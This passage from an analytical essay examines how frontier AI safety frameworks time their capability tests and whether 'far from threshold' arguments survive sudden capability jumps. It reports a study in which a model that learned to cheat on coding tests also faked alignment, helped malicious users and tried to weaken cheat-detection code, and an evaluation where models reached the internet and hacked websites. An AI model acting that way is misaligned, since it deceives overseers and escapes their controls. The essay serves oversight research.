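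The last score is also uncertain. With 200 questions, a measured score of 20% is compatible with a true score of up to about 25%, which raises the required width from 6.3 to 7.9 doublings. Poor elicitation (getting less out of a model than a determined user could) can have a larger effect. If better prompts would have brought the score to 30%, the required width rises to 10.4 doublings.

In a comment on the forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team made an inability argument of this kind about the company's 2024 tests. The commenter acknowledged significant under-elicitation, but thought the models were far enough from the thresholds that the risk of crossing them was low even with better elicitation. That may well have been right, but the margin has to be large enough to cover both the under-elicitation and whatever capability the model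 gains before the next test, combined.

### What the frameworks now require

Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report describes the company's models as they were up to 30 days before publication, so the evidence in the latest report can be up to seven months old. Anthropic must do an extra analysis between reports if it publicly releases a model it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or if it finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. For an internal model, it has 30 days from that finding. The policy sets no interval in terms of computing power and no numerical safety margin.

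OpenAI combines frequent automated tests with slower studies by experts. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that advances in reasoning let OpenAI improve models more often, "sometimes without major new training runs", so its tests have to keep up. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI's sensible elicitation rule, which treats any one-time measurement of a frontier model's abilities as a lower bound. A lower bound can't establish the first premise by itself, because the argument needs an upper bound. OpenAI has since added its *Frontier Governance Framework* for its legal duties, but still uses the Preparedness Framework.

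Google DeepMind bases its rules on Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could pose severe risks without further safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) describes "early-warning evaluations" as the core of its risk assessment. In April 2026, the company added lower Tracked Capability Levels in some domains. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, reaching one triggers an assessment and proportionate safeguards before the model reaches a critical level.

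A lower level gives a warning only if a test takes place while the model is between the two levels. Suppose the tracked level corresponds to a score of 25% and the critical level to 50%. A logistic curve rises from 25% to 50% in exactly a quarter of its transition width. With a test at every doubling, a warning is therefore certain only if the transition is at least four doublings wide. If the transition is one doubling wide, the chance of a warning is one in four.

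Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the Code requires lighter-touch evaluations at appropriate trigger points during development and a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says developers must define measurable, capability-based risk tiers in advance, so that they can't change how much risk they accept just before a release. The Code also calls for a safety margin to allow for capability gains after the assessment, but developers choose its size.

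### The older fixed intervals

Earlier policies set numerical thresholds for testing and measured progress in effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms). From October 2024, Anthropic called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of improvements made after pretraining. The time limit had previously been three months, which in Anthropic's experience led its teams to test often at the expense of testing well. Google DeepMind's 2024 schedule called for testing after a sixfold rise in effective compute or three months of fine-tuning, according to the forum post *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*.

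Both companies also wanted a buffer. Anthropic's first policy mentioned a sixfold buffer, and Google DeepMind planned to build "an adequate safety buffer" into its early-warning tests to account for the gap between rounds of testing. If a model really is a factor of six short of the threshold, a test after a factor of four comes in time, however the score changes in between.

But the additional compute needed to reach the threshold can't be inferred from a single score. On a logistic curve with a width of 8.2 doublings, a model at 20% needs six times as much compute to reach 50%. If the width is two doublings, it needs only about 1.5 times as much. The buffer therefore still depends on the assumption that learning is smooth.

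In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that it hadn't designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, and had relied on observations and rough predictions instead. It then dropped the number from its policy because it judged that the science of evaluations wasn't mature enough to predict the right buffer with confidence. That was a fair description of the evidence, but even without a stated number, anyone applying the policy still assumes a buffer when they decide that a model is far enough from a threshold.

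### Which texts assume gradual change

The clearest statement of the assumption is in the same October 2024 review, where Anthropic considered the missing buffer a minimal risk because, at the time, "capability improvements happen more smoothly with scale". Anthropic added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

Other texts imply this assumption. Google DeepMind (2024) promised to test often enough to "have notice before that threshold is reached", which is possible only if a model spends some time near the threshold before crossing it. A 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy a model under existing safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. A good test is enough to establish this for a model that never changes, but continued development also requires a limit on how fast the distance can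 shrink.

More recent texts are less confident. The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the misalignment part of the report covers only the risks of present models, and would have liked projections for future ones (Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*). That narrower scope makes the assumption of no sudden jump less important, but it also makes the conclusions go out of date sooner.

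Anthropic has similarly told investors that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to the Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026).

### Six months is not a fixed amount of progress

Calendar intervals are simple to check, but the amount of progress in each one depends on how fast the developer is improving its models. In an example from Anthropic's policy, effective compute grows ninefold in a normal year and 81-fold in a year with twice the rate of progress. At the doubled rate, effective compute would grow ninefold in six months instead of threefold.

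METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much Anthropic's progress has sped up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the result as capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The table applies those figures to Anthropic's ninefold illustration, again with a score of 20% and a threshold of 50%.

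| Rate of progress | Growth in effective compute over six months | Width the argument needs, in doublings | Score after six months if the width is six doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 times | 5.0 | 44% |
| 1.3 times normal | 4.2 times | 6.5 | 53% |
| 2 times normal | 9 times | 10.0 | 72% |
| 3 times normal | 27 times | 15.1 | 89% |

This simplifies by treating a gain in capability as equivalent to growth in effective compute. Outsiders also can't check METR's estimate in detail, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Still, a six-month interval that was adequate at the normal rate is inadequate at every faster rate in the table, even though the learning curve is the same.

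External reviews also lag behind the models they assess. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, assessed Anthropic's models as they were on 15 July, sixteen weeks earlier. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from those models were low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. So the first premise was in doubt, regardless of what might happen between tests. Anthropic had warned in February that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated AI research was becoming harder and more subjective.

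### Fast change after pretraining

A testing interval defined by compute can miss post-training, the stages after pretraining in which developers teach a model to follow instructions, reason and use tools. If reinforcement learning uses a tenth as much compute as everything before it, it increases the total by a factor of only 1.1. That increase would not trigger a rule that requires a test after each fourfold rise, however much the model changed. The older policies addressed this gap with separate time limits of three or six months.

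The best-known evidence of fast change in post-training is about a model's behavior more than its abilities. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers published a study of a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks, for instance by making a test pass without solving the problem. They first gave the model information about such cheats, through training documents or instructions, and then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks that Anthropic had used to train its real models. Besides learning to cheat, the model began to do things that nobody had rewarded. It pretended to be aligned, cooperated with malicious users and, in 12% of trials, tried to weaken code meant to detect cheating. The researchers reported that scores on all of their misalignment tests rose sharply when the model learned to cheat.

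That finding is good evidence that the two changes happened close together. Calling the rise sudden also requires knowing how many reinforcement-learning steps separate the tested checkpoints just before and after it, and preferably having several tested checkpoints during the rise.

The set-up probably also made the change happen earlier, since a model that already knows about a cheat doesn't have to find it by chance. But even a gradual rise would matter for safety cases. A developer who tested the model's behaviour only before reinforcement learning would have concluded that it was well behaved, and that would no longer have been true by the end of that one training stage.

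Differences between finished models can be large too. Mowshowitz describes the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to its successor Mythos Preview as "several release cycles big". The size of a rise also depends heavily on the measure. The August report compares an internal model, Model 2, with the released model Mythos 5. Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's overall capability index, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. On a test of whether models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. A limit on the rise per interval could therefore hold for the index but fail for the ability that matters.

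### Can a smoother measure give early warning?

One response to these problems is to find a measure that starts to change before the headline score does. Suppose a developer tests a model at five successive doublings, and its true success rates on a dangerous task are 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 9% and 50%. With 200 attempts per test, the first two tests will most likely record no successes, the third about two, and the fourth about 18. On a plot of accuracy, the ability seems to appear within two doublings. But the log-odds of the true rates rise by about 2.3 from each test to the next, so someone who knew the first three rates could have predicted the last two.

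A success rate of 0.01% is hard to measure because expecting even three successes takes 30,000 attempts, which is practical for short questions but not for tasks that take an AI agent hours. Recording the log-likelihood that the model assigns to a correct answer takes less compute, and it gives a number even when the model almost never produces that answer. Schaeffer and colleagues' GPT-3 arithmetic results support this approach, because models that had seemed unable to do the problems turned out to be partly right.

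Scoring each step of a long task separately can help in the same way, just as per-token accuracy rises well before exact match does.

Sceptics reply that this works only if someone knows what to measure. A long task may have thousands of successful routes, and the likelihood of one written-out solution is weak evidence about the others. For some dangerous tasks, no evaluator has a complete solution or would want to write one. Continuous measures also don't always move early. Du and colleagues found that the probability of the right answer on two exams stayed at chance until the loss reached a particular level.

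Internal warning signs have a similar limitation. Howe could use previous-token heads to forecast copying because earlier research had identified the components that copying needs. Nobody has identified the components a model would need to plan a cyberattack, for example.

A test can also stop working at the top of its range. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's clearest evaluations have saturated and no longer register gains in capability. The developer then has to switch to a harder test, which has no record of how much scores can rise in one interval. METR recommended in its May review that Anthropic report more leading indicators. This suggests that better ones are available, but doesn't guarantee one for each threat.

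How credible early warning is probably depends on the ability. It is most credible when a dangerous task consists of known steps that evaluators can score separately, and least credible when nobody has thought to test for the ability. In that case, a precursor may improve smoothly, but evaluators would recognise it only after the ability had appeared.

### Making the argument work without smoothness

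Another reply is that developers don't need to know the shape of the curve if they keep large margins, test often and use quick tests to decide when to run slower ones. Under the earlier formula, a developer who tests after every fourfold increase in training and acts at a score of 20% needs the transition to be wider than 6.3 doublings. If the developer acts at 1% instead and tests after every 5% increase, a width of 0.07 doublings is enough. That takes about 14 tests per doubling, which is realistic only if most of them are automated.

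Margins and frequent tests therefore make the assumption much weaker, but they don't remove it, because they wouldn't protect against a rise within a single step. Accepting that risk might be reasonable, since almost none of the transitions researchers have traced closely are that fast, but developers should state it in the safety case.

The quick tests have to respond to the ability that the full test measures. Developers can check this by adding the skill, or a harmless stand-in, to a copy of a checkpoint. False alarms are usually tolerable, since a weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would cause about one unnecessary in-depth study every five months. Missing a rise in the ability is more serious, and running a test more often doesn't help if it can't detect the ability at all.

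*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, August 2026) describes quick internal tests of Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released. After a few days of results and expert assessments, the company concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, and it announced this the next day. This conclusion required only that the inability argument no longer worked, so OpenAI didn't have to show that Astra had these capabilities or know how quickly they had developed.

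Testing every version before anyone uses it removes the need for the second premise, except for gains from better prompts and tools. The EU Code's assessment before market placement has this advantage for released models. It doesn't cover everything that happens earlier, because a model may already be acting through real tools during reinforcement learning and testing. Mowshowitz points out that in one Anthropic evaluation, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only in a later review, prompted by events at OpenAI. For these stages, a safety case needs reliable isolation and monitoring as well as test scores.

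Another option is to limit how much progress can happen between tests. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes speed limits on AI development, which would do this. Shared limits on pretraining loss would also do this if loss tracked the dangerous ability.

### What a reviewer should require

A reviewer should first ask for a numerical bound that specifies the measure, the size of the rise and the period, such as "The score on these 500 tasks will rise by less than 40 points before the next test." A claim like "The model is far from the threshold" is too vague to check. The threshold also has to stay fixed. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" certain attackers, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. Anthropic says the new wording better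 matches the threat. A change like this alters the margin even when the model stays the same, so a reviewer should see the results against both versions.

The safety case should next state which checkpoints and models the developer tested to get the bound, how much training separated them, and the largest rise in score it has seen over an interval of that length. The next test should come after a set amount of training or a set number of weeks, whichever is sooner, with a separate trigger for post-training. If the developer's past tests were all a factor of four apart, they can't support a claim about how much the score rises within a factor of 1.4, unless the score never falls.

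A sensitivity check shows how easily the conclusion changes. For example, a model might score 10% against a threshold of 50% and be tested again after one doubling.

| Change in assumptions | Narrowest transition the argument can survive, in doublings |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0 |
| True score is at the upper limit for 500 questions (12%) | 2.2 |
| Installing safeguards takes another half doubling | 3.0 |
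| Better elicitation would have given 20% | 3.2 |
| Progress is twice as fast | 4.0 |
| The last three changes together | 9.5 |

Each change looks modest, but three of them together raise the required width almost fivefold. The time needed to install safeguards is easy to overlook. The margin has to last until they are in place, because finding a problem in a test doesn't make the model safe.

Finally, the developer needs a plan in case the bound fails. The plan should say which result triggers it, who decides, and what happens to the model in the meantime, such as removing its access to tools, restricting internal use or stopping the training run. Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. The current policy commits to delays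 only in particular circumstances, for example when Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic says that it remains free to pause in other cases. A reviewer can't count on an optional pause, so a safety case that relies on one should say in advance which test result would start it.
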